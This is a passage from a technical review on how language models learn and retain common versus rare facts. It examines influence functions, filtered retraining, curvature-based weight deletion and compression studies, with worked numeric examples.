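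For questions that can't be reduced to a pair of names, they selected documents with BM25, a standard search formula that scores a document by the words it shares with a query and gives rare words more weight. On SciQ, a set of science questions, replacing these documents cut the smaller model's accuracy on newly learned questions from 89.8% to 48.3%, compared with a baseline of 25%. Replacing documents selected with a neural search method cut accuracy only to 59.4%.

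In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) replaced the people, places, companies and other named entities in the training text with placeholders such as PERSON184, using the same placeholder for each entity throughout a document. They then trained pairs of models, one on the original text and one on the altered text. In one version of the experiment, with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 2.5 billion tokens, they varied the share of names replaced. Closed-book accuracy is an average over two sets of questions.

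| Detected names replaced | Joint mentions left, if names are replaced independently | Closed-book accuracy | Accuracy expected from hiding names in the questions alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 34.1% | 34.1% |
| 50% | 25% | 20.9% | 17.1% |
| 75% | 6% | 9.0% | 8.5% |
| 100% | 0% | 2.9% | 0% |

The second and last columns are this report's own calculations. The experiment can be read as reducing how often facts appear in training. Each of the first two steps cuts the joint mentions to a quarter of their previous number and produces a similar drop, 13.2 and 11.9 points, as Kandpal and colleagues' logarithmic relationship would predict.

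But Cohen and colleagues normally apply the same replacement to the test questions. A question about where PERSON184 was born can't be answered, so if the questions lose their names at the same rate as the training text, accuracy would fall by nearly the same amounts even if the weights still held every fact. The study lists the same 2.9% for a fully anonymized model tested on inputs with their original names, which would count against this explanation, but its discussion of that test covers only tasks with supporting text. The experiment would be easier to interpret if the study reported closed-book accuracy with the original names at every level of replacement.

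The program that detects names also missed 10 to 13% of mentions. It missed rare names more often, so the treatment was weakest for tail facts.

Removing sentences also leaves less text to learn from, which could lower accuracy by itself. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), a study of Persian, includes a control for this. One altered corpus omits every sentence that contains both the subject and the object of a test fact, and another omits every sentence that names the subject. The control corpus omits randomly chosen sentences that mention no subject or object from the test.

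### Estimating the effect without retraining

Influence functions estimate leave-one-out effects from a single trained model. The derivation starts with the average loss over N training passages, L = (1/N)Σℓᵢ, and assumes training has reached a minimum, where the gradient of L is zero. Near this minimum, moving the weights by a small step δ changes the gradient from zero to approximately Hδ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction.

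Leaving out passage z removes its term from the average. If g is the gradient of the loss on z, the remaining loss has the gradient −g/N at the old weights. They are therefore no longer at a minimum, and they settle where the gradient is zero again:

Hδ − g/N = 0, so δ = (1/N)H⁻¹g

Now take a query, such as the sentence "The capital of Poland is Warsaw", and let q be the gradient of the model's loss on it. The loss on the query changes by about

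qᵀδ = (1/N)qᵀH⁻¹g

This is the influence of z on the query. If it is positive, removing z would raise the loss, so z supported the answer.

The inverse Hessian makes a large difference. The table compares two training examples for a model with two weights, whose curvatures are 4 and 0.1, and a query with the gradient (1, 1). It leaves out the factor 1/N.

| Gradient of the example | Similarity to the query (qᵀg) | Influence | Influence with damping of 0.1 |
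|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 10 | 5 |

The two examples are equally similar to the query, but the second has 40 times the influence. The rest of the training data strongly constrain the first weight, so the loss curves sharply in that direction and leaving out one example hardly changes the weight. The rest of the data barely constrain the second weight, so leaving out the second example changes it much more.

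Fact frequency enters the formula through curvature. If every passage that uses a direction adds the same amount to its curvature, a direction used by 1,000 passages has 1,000 times the curvature of one used by a single passage. For examples with equally large gradients, influence along the more heavily used direction is then 1,000 times smaller. Passages about common facts also tend to have smaller gradients, because the model predicts them well.

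Damping adds a small constant to every curvature before the matrix is inverted, so that a curvature near zero doesn't produce an enormous score. In the example, a damping of 0.1 lowers the score by 2% in the well-used direction and by half in the little-used one. If rare facts depend on directions that few passages use, damping makes the passages that contain them look less influential than they are.

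The derivation also relies on assumptions that don't hold for large models. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) points out that developers rarely train language models to a minimum of the loss, and that the loss often has directions with zero or negative curvature. Damping makes the matrix invertible, but the result no longer estimates quite what leave-one-out retraining measures. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou et al., 2026) therefore treats influence as the trained model's response to giving a passage more weight, rather than as a forecast of what retraining would produce.

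### Approximating the curvature

Even a small GPT-2 model has about 124 million weights, so its Hessian would have around 15 quadrillion entries. Practical methods differ mainly in what they use instead of the full Hessian.

TracIn, introduced in 2020, ignores curvature. One step of gradient descent on passage z moves the weights by −ηg and changes the query's loss by −ηqᵀg, where η is the learning rate. TracIn adds up these effects over versions of the model saved during training. It doesn't assume that training reached a minimum, but it counts a passage's effect even if later training undid it. GradSim, the variant that Sindlinger and colleagues tested, compares compressed gradients and also ignores curvature. It would rate the two examples in the table as equally influential.

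TrackStar, from 2025, replaces the Hessian with a matrix that records how gradient entries vary together, over both training passages and queries. This gives less weight to directions in which many gradients are large, much as the first direction gets less weight in the worked case. Building the matrix takes one pass over the training data.

K-FAC comes closest to the actual curvature, at least in theory. Since the gradient of a weight matrix is the product of an input and an error signal, K-FAC records how inputs vary with each other and how error signals vary with each other, and combines the two. For a matrix of 768 by 3,072 weights, the full curvature has about 5.6 trillion entries, whereas the two factors together have about 10 million. The price is the assumption that inputs and error signals vary independently. EK-FAC makes a further pass over the data to correct the size of the curvature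 in each direction. (Researchers also use K-FAC to decide which parts of a weight matrix to delete.)

Most versions also divide each gradient by its length. This stops a few passages with huge gradients from topping every list, but it changes what the scores mean.

### Tracing facts back to the training text

If influence functions work for facts, we might expect the passages with the highest influence on a factual query to state the fact. Sindlinger and colleagues review three earlier tests, and the gradient methods did not do well in any of them.

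In 2022, Akyürek and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on templated sentences stating facts it did not already know, so they knew which training examples stated each fact. BM25 found these examples better than TracIn did. In 2025, Chang and colleagues tested TrackStar on pretraining data, and BM25 was again better than TrackStar at finding passages that support a fact. That same year, Ruis and colleagues used EK-FAC with models of 7 and 35 billion parameters. Documents supporting the fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55% of cases.

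These results could mean that the approximations are poor, or that the passages that contribute most to an answer often do not state it. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) cites the study by Chang and colleagues in support of the second explanation, and adds that the gap between influence and explicit statement narrowed in larger models. BM25 cannot distinguish between the two explanations because it searches for shared words and uses no information about the model.

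### A test with filtered training text

Sindlinger and colleagues combined influence functions with retraining to check whether a model had learned a fact from specific passages. They studied facts and four grammatical patterns. They trained GPT-2 models on two English datasets, one with 5.6 billion tokens from Common Corpus, a collection of freely usable text, and one with 4.8 billion tokens from Wikipedia.

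They took their facts from the BEAR probe, which has 7,731. A model had to rank the correct object above all other candidates, about 32 on average, in each of three phrasings. They kept only facts whose subject and object appear together at least ten times in the training text, because they expected the models to have too little evidence for the others. This left 601 facts for Common Corpus and 3,221 for Wikipedia.

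For each of these facts the model had learned, they removed all sentences containing both names. They also removed sentences with only one of the names, unless that name had 30,000 or more mentions, since deleting every sentence about France, for example, would change the whole corpus. Then they trained a second model on the remaining text.

The filtering reduced overall accuracy surprisingly little, from 18.8% to 15.1% for Common Corpus and from 20.5% to 17.3% for Wikipedia. The net drops were small because gains on some facts offset much of the loss on others. The full Wikipedia model had learned about 660 facts, and the filtered model failed on 261 of them, or 40%. Since its accuracy fell by only 3.2 percentage points, the filtered model must have got about 160 other facts right that the full model got wrong.

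Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these gains to competition among candidate answers. For example, if the filter removes Warsaw from the text, the model becomes less likely to answer Warsaw when asked about the Czech Republic, so Prague can become its top answer. Part of the turnover may be chance, because the two models saw their data in different orders and there was only one of each kind. Random guessing would get almost no fact right in all three phrasings, so it probably doesn't explain the roughly 400 facts that survived filtering. The likely reasons are the same as for Christoph and colleagues' facts with a count of zero: related text, informed guesses and missed mentions.

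They then calculated influence for the facts that only the full model had learned. For each query, they searched a sample of five million sentences plus the sentences removed for that fact. To separate the fact from the general topic, they scored each sentence by an influence contrast:

influence on "Paris is in France" − influence on "Paris is in Germany"

On this measure, for the Common Corpus model, at most 35% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained both names, and for the Wikipedia model, at most 26% did. TrackStar did best on facts, with K-FAC close behind and GradSim last. The methods did much better on one of the grammatical patterns, found in sentences such as "There are few cars". Up to 86% of the top ten sentences for that pattern had the right construction.

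A precision of 26% is still far better than chance. If 50 sentences in the pool contain both names, selecting sentences at random would give a precision of about 0.001%. BM25 did worse than the best influence method here, mainly because of the contrast. The two versions of a query differ only in the answer, so contrasting them reduces BM25 to a search for "France". BM25 did substantially better without the contrast.

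With K-FAC and the Wikipedia model, 66% of the ten most influential sentences contained only one of the two names, and 19% contained both. Smaller groups stated the relation for a different entity or used its wording, such as "capital of", without any entity. Fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." made up 22%, overlapping with the other categories. Dividing gradients by their length favours fragments because it makes all gradients equally long, and a name contributes most of the gradient in a fragment but only part of it in a long sentence.

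The experiment provides little evidence about very rare facts, because it would have excluded the valve maker's chief executive, with two mentions. The models are also small, each condition has one training run, and the search covered only a sample of the remaining text. Name matching probably missed some mentions.

### Whether sentences with one name are errors

The 66% could be right as an account of learning, though it would be a failure if the aim were to find sources for a fact. Single names are far more common in text than joint mentions, and Nadkarni and colleagues found that removing documents with either name suppressed learning, while removing joint mentions only weakened it. A sentence about Paris that never mentions France may make the model's representation of Paris more distinct, which the model may need to recall anything about the city.

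To decide, researchers have to remove the sentences with high influence and train again. Dai, Zhou and colleagues did this for grammar, using five models of about 67 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia text. They ranked every sentence by its influence on 15 grammatical preferences, such as choosing "themselves" over "herself" after "most adults". For each preference, they set aside sentences that show the pattern directly, removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest (about 2.5% of the corpus) and retrained.

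Removing the sentences EK-FAC chose lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency, for every preference and in all five models. The median difference was about 12 percentage points. Removing 60,000 sentences chosen by BM25 lowered accuracy less than removing EK-FAC's choices. Removing 60,000 direct examples of a pattern also lowered it less, for the five patterns with enough examples to compare. EK-FAC had therefore found sentences that affected accuracy even though they did not contain the pattern.

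But grammar is a favourable case, because related constructions follow shared rules. A similar experiment on facts would remove the influential sentences that mention only one of a fact's two names, keep every sentence that mentions both, and test whether recall falls more than it does after removing random sentences that mention only that same name.

### Adding up influence over a frequency bucket

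To compare what common and rare facts contribute, one could add up influence over a whole bucket. The formula makes this easy, because the gradients of separate passages simply add:

I(bucket) = (1/N)qᵀH⁻¹Σg

The sum is over all passages that state a fact in the bucket, and q can be the average gradient of queries about those facts. The entire bucket then needs only one multiplication by the inverse Hessian.

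The total depends heavily on how many passages the bucket contains. A head bucket of 20 facts with 10,000 passages each has 200,000 passages, while a tail bucket of 20,000 facts with three each has 60,000. The head bucket could have the larger total even if each of its passages had much less influence, so ranking the buckets by influence per bucket, per fact or per passage can give three different orders. The sum of the scores also estimates a change in loss only if the gradients keep their original lengths. If they are scaled to the same length, as in the studies of Sindlinger and colleagues and Dai, Zhou and colleagues, the scores can still be used to rank passages.

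A more serious problem is that the effect of removing a group of examples is generally not the sum of the effects of removing each example alone. If the curve from Christoph and colleagues' medium LLaMA model described what happens when sentences about one fact are removed, it would show how large the gap could be.

| Sentences with both names | Recall lost by removing one | That loss times the number of sentences | Recall lost by removing all |
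|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.8 points | 7.7 points | 10.9 points |
| 100 | 0.06 points | 6.0 points | 37.4 points |
| 1,000 | 0.005 points | 4.6 points | 49.6 points |

Adding up the influence of each sentence gives about 70% of the effect of removing them all when a fact appears in two sentences, but less than a tenth when it appears in 1,000, because each removal is measured while the other 999 sentences are still there. The sum would therefore make common facts look much less dependent on their passages than they are. In these figures, it even makes the common fact look less dependent than the rare one, when it is actually more dependent.

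The influence formula has the same problem because it keeps H fixed. Suppose the curvature in the flat direction of the earlier example is 0.1, and the passages in a bucket supply 0.08 of it. Removing them all leaves a curvature of 0.02, so the weights move five times as far as the formula predicts. The sum can also be too large. If the model needs both the directory entry and the newspaper article to learn the chief executive's name, removing either one means it doesn't learn the name, and the sum counts the same loss twice.

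Nishida and colleagues avoid the problem by instead measuring how far each example moves the weights towards their final values. A batch's contribution is the amount by which its update reduces the squared distance between the current and final weights. If a single weight goes from 0 to 1 on its way to 10, the squared distance falls from 100 to 81, so the batch contributes 19. If two examples each supplied half of that step, each contributes 9.5. Under plain gradient descent, the examples' contributions add up exactly to the batch's contribution, so one could total them for any group of examples. Developers usually train with optimizers such as Adam, for which the division among examples is only approximate.

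They estimated contributions for the Pythia models, whose training data and intermediate versions are public, and grouped the examples by how hard they were for a large model to predict. In the middle of training, the hardest fifth accounted for about 25% of the total (after rescaling to positive values) and the easiest fifth for about 15%. The shares were more even early and late in training. Each example was a sequence of 2,048 tokens, which can contain dozens of facts of different frequencies. Text can also be hard to predict for reasons unrelated to rare facts, and an example that moves the weights towards their final values does not necessarily improve recall of any particular fact.

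None of the experiments described here adds up influence over groups of facts with similar frequency. A researcher could do this for several frequency groups with OLMo 2, since its training text, frequency counts and intermediate versions are available. Retraining once without the passages for a group of common facts, and once without those for a group of rare facts, would show how far each group's sum is from the actual effect of removing its passages.

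## Deleting parts of the weights to see which facts survive

Influence functions use the inverse Hessian to estimate what a passage contributed to an answer. Researchers can also use curvature to choose which parts of a trained model to delete, and then check which questions the model still answers correctly.

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) deleted parts of the weights of the seven-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model to stop it from reciting memorized passages. The model also lost many facts, far more for some relations than for others.

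### Ranking the parts of a matrix by curvature

They first ran about 20 million tokens of training text through the model. At each position, they recorded the vector x that enters a weight matrix W and the gradient g of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. To compute g, they drew the "correct" next token from the model's own predictions, so the method needs no labelled data. With vectors written as columns, they then averaged over all positions:

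A = average of xxᵀ

G = average of ggᵀ

These are the two factors of K-FAC. The eigenvectors of each factor are directions at right angles to each other, and each eigenvector has an eigenvalue. The eigenvalue μⱼ of A is the average squared size of the inputs along direction vⱼ. The eigenvalue λᵢ of G is the average squared size of the gradients along direction uᵢ, so it is large if small changes to the output in that direction often affect the loss.

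Next, they rewrote W in terms of these directions:

W = Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ

Each component measures how much of vⱼ the input contains and adds Cᵢⱼ times that amount of uᵢ to the output. K-FAC estimates the curvature of a component as λᵢμⱼ. The researchers kept the components with the highest estimated curvature until they had 60% of the total, and set the coefficients of all the others to zero.

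Suppose a small matrix has λ values of 9 and 1 and μ values of 8 and 2, which give a total curvature of 100.

| Component | Coefficient C | Curvature | Running total | Fate when keeping 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₁v₁ᵀ | 2 | 9 × 8 = 72 | 72 | Kept |
| u₁v₂ᵀ | 3 | 9 × 2 = 18 | 90 | Deleted |
| u₂v₁ᵀ | 1 | 1 × 8 = 8 | 98 | Deleted |
| u₂v₂ᵀ | 4 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 100 | Deleted |

The edit removes three of the four components but only 28% of the curvature. It does not depend on the coefficients, so it deletes the last component even though that component has the largest coefficient.

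In OLMo-2, the edit changed the two MLP matrices that take the layer's input, in layers 23, 24 and 25 of 32. These matrices and layers were chosen to suppress memorized text while preserving general ability.

### Why a memorized passage is sharp alone and flat on average

If a model has memorized a passage exactly, a small change to the weights it uses to recall that passage can greatly raise the loss on it but hardly affects the loss on other passages. Earlier research linked memorized examples to high curvature because it measured the loss on one example at a time. K-FAC averages over all passages, so the same weights can have low curvature.

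Suppose 1,000 passages all use one shared direction, perhaps for grammar, which has a curvature of 1 for each passage. Each passage also has a private direction, with a curvature of 100 for that passage and 0 for the others. Averaged over all the passages, the shared direction has a curvature of 1 and each private direction has a curvature of 100/1,000 = 0.1. A private direction can therefore be 100 times sharper than the shared one for its own passage but ten times flatter on average. Deleting it stops the model from reciting that passage but hardly raises the average loss.

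Because curvature adds up over passages, the edit should leave common facts intact. If 50 of the 1,000 passages use a direction for the same fact, that direction has an average curvature of 5, well above that of the shared direction.

However, confident predictions weaken this relationship. If the model gives a token a probability of p, the curvature with respect to that token's score is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. A fact predicted with probability 0.99 could therefore appear 25 times as often as one predicted with probability 0.5 and still contribute about the same total curvature.

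Merullo and colleagues checked that memorized text activates the low-curvature directions more strongly than other text does. At the input of the MLP in layer 22, the half of the directions with the lowest curvature responded 23.1% more strongly to memorized passages than to other text, while the tenth with the highest curvature responded 26% more strongly to other text. The differences are moderate, so both kinds of text activate directions at both ends of the range.

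### What the model could still do

The edit removed nearly all of the model's ability to recite memorized text. Before the edit, the model could complete almost every passage in a set of memorized web text, producing the next 48 tokens exactly when given 64. Afterwards, it completed 3.4% of them. It still completed 16.1% of a second set, which contained famous historical quotations.

| Test | Before | After | Share retained |
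|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized web text | 99.9% | 3.4% | 3% |
| Memorized quotations | 99.9% | 16.1% | 16% |
| School arithmetic problems (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% | 66% |
| PopQA | 80.7% | 59.8% | 74% |
| TriviaQA, from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% | 83% |
| Relations (26 kinds of fact) | 74.9% | 64.4% | 86% |
| TriviaQA, with the relevant Wikipedia page | 76.0% | 72.0% | 95% |

Across all tests, the model kept 74 to 86% of its accuracy on closed-book questions and 93 to 99% on open-book questions, which come with a source text. On logical reasoning, it kept 95 to 106%.

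On TriviaQA, the edit lowered accuracy by 13.2 points when the model answered without the Wikipedia page and by 4 points when it had the page. If the edit had damaged the model's ability to understand questions or name an answer, accuracy should have fallen about as much in both cases. Most of the loss therefore comes from the model's reduced ability to recall facts from its weights.

Balanced Subnet, another method, uses examples of the text it should remove to learn which individual weights to switch off. It cut recitation of the web text to 6.0% and raised the average loss on ordinary text slightly more than the K-FAC edit did, but TriviaQA accuracy fell only to 76.6% and PopQA accuracy to 77.9%. So an edit can suppress recitation without losing as many facts as the K-FAC edit did. Balanced Subnet's reported Relations score is 0.268, while the others are around 70, which may reflect either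 a collapse in performance or an error in units. Balanced Subnet also left 60% of the quotations intact, far more than the K-FAC edit did, because its examples didn't include them.

Arithmetic suffered more than factual recall, so the deleted components do more than store facts. In one problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same steps as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The original model may have memorized many sums, or it may calculate them with precise mechanisms that it uses for few passages. Merullo and colleagues say they can only speculate about which.

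The figures for recitation and for facts are also hard to compare. A model that got each token right 93% of the time, independently, would produce 48 correct tokens in a row only 3% of the time, while an answer such as "Warsaw" needs just one or two. The low score for recitation therefore exaggerates how much more memorized text depends on the deleted components than facts do.

### Frequent and infrequent relations

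Losses varied widely within the Relations set. Accuracy on countries' largest cities and bands' lead singers changed by a few points at most, but accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78% relative to the unedited model. A model that could name half of the chief executives before the edit would be able to name only 11% afterwards.

Merullo and colleagues describe the relations that held up best as the more frequent ones, but they did not count mentions in OLMo-2's training text. They ranked the relations by how readily an earlier OLMo model, trained on different text, had formed a linear map for each. This ranking is a reasonable but rough substitute for counting how often a subject and object appear together, and it doesn't give the frequency of any individual company.

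Relations also differ in ways other than frequency. Companies replace their chief executives, so the training text may name several people for the same firm. A company's name rarely hints at who runs it, while a country's largest city is often its capital. Comparing facts within one relation would avoid most of these differences. Researchers could count how often each company appears with its chief executive in OLMo-2's training text and check whether the less frequent pairs disappear first.

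The 78% was also measured only on chief executives the model could name to begin with, which probably excludes the head of the valve maker. Still, the experiment gives some evidence that, at least in these three layers, less frequent kinds of fact depend more on components the model hardly uses for most text.

### When deletion improves answers on rare facts

Two years earlier, Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) got what looks like the opposite result from a similar experiment in *The Truth is in There*. When they deleted parts of weight matrices, models answered more questions correctly, mainly ones about facts that appeared less often in the training text.

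Their method, LASER, splits a weight matrix into outer products, as Muon does with the gradient, and orders them by singular value:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

LASER keeps the largest terms in one matrix's singular value decomposition and deletes the rest. The researcher tries different matrices, layers and amounts of deletion, and uses the combination that helps most. In GPT-J, truncating the MLP matrices hurt performance in early layers and began to help around layer 20. The best single-layer edit raised accuracy on the true facts in CounterFact from 13.3% to 24.1%. The model's perplexity on its training text, a measure of how badly it predicts each token, rose only from 4.8 to 5.0. Deleting more terms added correct answers without losing any.

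LASER shows that for many rare facts in GPT-J, the small terms in that matrix did not hold the only copy of the answer. In the simplest theory of training, the smallest terms are the rarest facts, so truncation should instead erase those facts first.

Sharma and colleagues attribute the improvement to the removal of noise in the small terms, which had overridden an answer that the rest of the model could supply. On the questions that LASER corrected, the original model had mostly answered with common words such as "the" or "of". When they kept only the small terms, the model produced either such words or a wrong answer of the right type.

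Part of the gain may come from the scoring, which required the next token to be the answer. A model that begins with "the" fails this test even if it would have given the right answer a few words later. Rare facts also had more room to improve, because GPT-J already got more of the common ones right.

The LASER and K-FAC results are compatible if the deleted components help the model recall some rare facts and interfere with its recall of others.

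| | Score from kept components | Score from deleted components | Total before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact 1: right answer | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Fact 1: "the" | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Fact 2: right answer | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Fact 2: wrong answer | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Deleting part of the weights can correct a model's answer about one fact and ruin its answer about another. GPT-J started at 13.3% accuracy, so it had many wrong answers that a deletion could correct. OLMo-2 started at 75 to 81% on its closed-book tests, so a deletion could ruin more of its answers.

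The two studies also chose their edits for different purposes. LASER searches for the deletion that most improves accuracy, while Merullo and colleagues looked for one that erased memorized text. A term with a small singular value doesn't necessarily have low curvature, because singular values depend only on the weights, while curvature depends on how the model uses them when processing text. The two rankings still seem to overlap in practice, since an edit based on singular values suppressed recitation in OLMo-2 about as well as the K-FAC edit did.

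In an image classifier, one deletion can both remove memorized labels and improve accuracy. Merullo and colleagues trained a classifier in which 10% of the training images had random wrong labels. Before the edit, it gave the memorized wrong label for 81.6% of these images and the true label for 10.5%. After a K-FAC edit to the first and last layers, it gave the memorized label for 3.5% and the true label for 66.5%, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

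### Why compression might remove rare facts first

Developers often compress models to make them cheaper to run. Quantization rounds each weight to one of a few values (16 with four bits, 4 with two), and pruning sets weights to zero or removes whole layers. Both methods show what a model loses when its weights hold less information, although neither targets facts specifically.

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) found in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* that average accuracy doesn't show much of the damage from pruning. They trained 30 image classifiers at each level of pruning to separate real changes from chance. Removing 90% of the weights lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, from 76.7% to 72.6%. But accuracy on 637 of the 1,000 classes changed by significantly more or less than the average, and the largest losses were concentrated in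 a small group of classes. Quantization to eight bits affected between 119 and 144 classes in this way.

They also identified images for which the pruned models' most common prediction differed from that of the unpruned models. These affected images made up about 10% of the test images at 90% pruning. Even the unpruned models classified only 39.8% of such images correctly. The 85 people who described a sample of images judged that 44% of the affected ones required a distinction between very similar classes, compared with 9% of the others. They judged the label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the affected images and 9% of the others.

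Hooker and colleagues conclude that compression harms accuracy on a "long-tail of less frequent instances", but their ImageNet results are for unusual and ambiguous images, not images counted as infrequent. An ambiguous photograph is also a poor comparison for a rare fact, which may be stated clearly even if it appears in only two passages.

A theoretical argument for the same prediction appears in Ferrara (2026), in *QuantiBias*, a study of stereotypes in compressed language models. It assumes that each behaviour has its own direction in the weights, at right angles to the others, and that the strength of the signal along that direction increases with how often training reinforces the behaviour. If λ is the variance of this signal, an ideal compression method gives the behaviour

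½ log₂(λ/θ) bits

or none if λ is below the cut-off θ. The cut-off rises as the total number of bits falls. For three behaviours with variances of 16, 4 and 1, a budget of three bits gives them 2, 1 and 0 bits. With only one bit in total, the first behaviour gets it and the other two get nothing. The least reinforced behaviours therefore disappear first.

Ferrara acknowledges that real quantizers are not ideal in this sense, but a weaker version of the argument applies to ordinary rounding. If the gap between allowed values is δ and the variance is λ, the relative error is proportional to δ²/λ, so it is 16 times as large for a variance of 1 as for a variance of 16. Removing one bit doubles δ, which quadruples the error for every behaviour.

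For facts, the weakest step is the assumption that more frequent facts have stronger signals. Training hardly changes the weights once the model predicts a fact well, so a fact with 100,000 mentions need not have a much stronger signal than one with 1,000. Facts can also share directions. And a large relative error changes an answer only if it exceeds the gap between the scores of the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one.

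*QuantiBias* doesn't test the proposition directly, because it measures stereotypes in open-ended answers and not how often training reinforced anything. Even the basic effect of compression is uncertain. When a language model from the same family as the model under test judged the answers, the rate of stereotypes rose from 4.2% to 7.8% as precision fell from about five bits per weight to one. With an independent judge, the rate was 23.8% at five bits, 26.7% at three and 26.6% at one. Ferrara calls the increase provisional.

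Compression could also harm rare facts because of how it chooses which weights to protect. Many methods choose by running a small sample of text, called calibration data, through the model. Ferrara shows that one such method gives little protection to behaviours that the sample does not exercise. *Frequency Matters* (Monaco, Cunegatti and colleagues, 2026) points out that random samples contain too many frequent words and miss many rare ones. In its experiments, selecting samples for a wide vocabulary raised average accuracy by only 0.6 to 0.9 points over random selection, on general tests that were not designed to measure rare facts.

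### Tail facts that keep more of their accuracy

The most extensive test on factual questions at first appears to contradict the prediction. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Semenova and colleagues, 2026) applied 11 compression methods to three models with eight or nine billion parameters (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B-it). Excluding one method that broke two of the models left 35 settings per model, or 105 in total.

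They sorted the PopQA questions into three equal groups by the subject's page views and calculated retention for each group:

retention = accuracy after compression / accuracy before compression

Head facts generally remained the most accurate group as long as the model still worked, but tail facts had higher retention than head facts in 104 of the 105 settings. With three standard quantization methods at four bits, every group stayed within 5.3 points of the model's overall retention. When pruning kept only two of every four neighbouring weights, or four of every eight, tail retention was 22.7 to 39.5 points above the overall figure and head retention was 3.6 to 14.4 points below it.

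The pattern was less consistent on Head-to-Tail, a set of about 18,000 questions about films, books, academic publications and general topics. Tail retention was higher in 82 of 105 settings, and the differences were usually smaller.

These counts overstate the independent evidence because all the settings use the same three models and two sets of questions. They also include models that answered almost no questions correctly. Llama with two-bit GPTQ, for example, answered only 1.05% of PopQA questions correctly, so its retention depends on very few answers.

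The calibration data makes the result more surprising. Wu and colleagues used 128 short passages of web text for quantization and 32 for most of the pruning methods. Samples that small can hardly cover obscure subjects, so any bias from them should have favoured facts about common subjects.

They also report a loss rate, but define it in two ways. Their formula divides the number of lost answers by all the questions in a group, while in the text they define it as the share of previously correct answers that became wrong. The published values fit the second definition. Uncompressed Llama answered 26.0% of PopQA questions correctly, so it could not lose correct answers to more than 26% of all questions, yet its loss rates reach 99.4%.

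With that definition, the head lost a larger share of its correct answers than the tail in 93 of 105 settings on PopQA, but in only 48 of 105 on Head-to-Tail. The second figure is hard to reconcile with sturdier storage of rare facts. Retention also depends on answers that were wrong before compression and right afterwards:

retention = 1 − loss rate + (new correct answers / previous correct answers)

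If both counts cover the same questions, then in at least 82 − 48 = 34 settings on Head-to-Tail, the tail kept more of its accuracy than the head despite losing at least as large a share of its correct answers. The tail's advantage in those settings came from new correct answers. Compression adds no facts to a model, so these answers must be lucky guesses or cases like LASER's, in which a deletion lets the model give an answer it already stored.

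### How guessing can raise retention

Guessing could explain much of the PopQA result even if compression destroys rare and common facts at the same rate. Suppose there are 100 questions about common facts and 100 about rare ones, and compression erases half of the stored facts but leaves the model's guesses unchanged.

| | Head before | Head after | Tail before | Tail after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
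| Correct from a stored fact | 45 | 22.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Correct by guessing | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Total correct | 50 | 27.5 | 15 | 12.5 |
| Retention | | 55% | | 83% |

The model forgot the same share of stored facts in both groups, but the tail appears much more robust. Even if the model had forgotten every stored fact in the tail, tail retention would still be 10/15 (67%), above the head's 55%.

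More generally, if a share s of the stored facts survives and guesses make up a share γ of the original correct answers, then

retention = s + (1 − s)γ

The totals in the example are close to the real ones. Llama's overall accuracy of 26.0% and the gap of about 30 points between the head and the other two groups imply accuracies of roughly 46% for the head and 16% for the others. The division into stored facts and guesses is invented, but PopQA includes questions about nationalities and occupations, which a model could guess. Wu and colleagues also accepted any response that contained a correct answer, so a response that listed three occupations had three chances to be right.

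The formula also predicts that as compression becomes stronger and s falls, the gap between tail and head will widen, then close when the model is too damaged even to guess sensibly. Wu and colleagues found this pattern with ShortGPT, a method that removes whole layers. The gap was widest, at up to 52.7 points, when they removed 10 to 15% of the layers, and it narrowed at 25%. But the same pattern could appear if rare facts really were sturdier, because every compression method destroys everything if it is strong enough.

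Guessing probably doesn't explain all of the difference between relations after the K-FAC edit. A model can hardly guess the name of a chief executive, so γ is near zero for that relation and the 22% retention is close to the true value of s. Accuracy on countries' largest cities remained at 97% of its original level. If the edit had also left only 22% of those stored facts, the formula would give γ = 0.96, which would implausibly mean that nearly all the original correct answers were guesses. The edit therefore probably spared more of the stored facts about largest cities, whether because of their frequency or for some other reason.

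### Separating guesses from sturdier storage

The easiest check is to repeat the PopQA analysis separately for each kind of relationship. If the advantage of rare facts comes from guessing, it should be large for occupations and countries and nearly disappear for film directors and authors, which are harder to guess. If rare facts are sturdier, the advantage should remain for directors and authors too.

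Researchers could also measure guessing directly by replacing each subject with an invented name of similar origin. If a model gives "actor" as the occupation of the invented person as readily as it does for the real one, its correct answer about the real person is weak evidence of a stored fact. Researchers could run this test before and after compression to estimate a guessing rate for each popularity group, then subtract that rate from the group's accuracy.

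Researchers could also keep only facts that the uncompressed model gets right in several phrasings, much as Calderon and colleagues did, and count how many survive compression. This removes many answers that are correct by chance, but it also selects the rare facts that the model recalls unusually reliably. To correct for this, they could pair each rare fact with a common one that involves the same relation and had the same probability in the uncompressed model. Any remaining difference in survival would then be harder to attribute to a higher initial probability.

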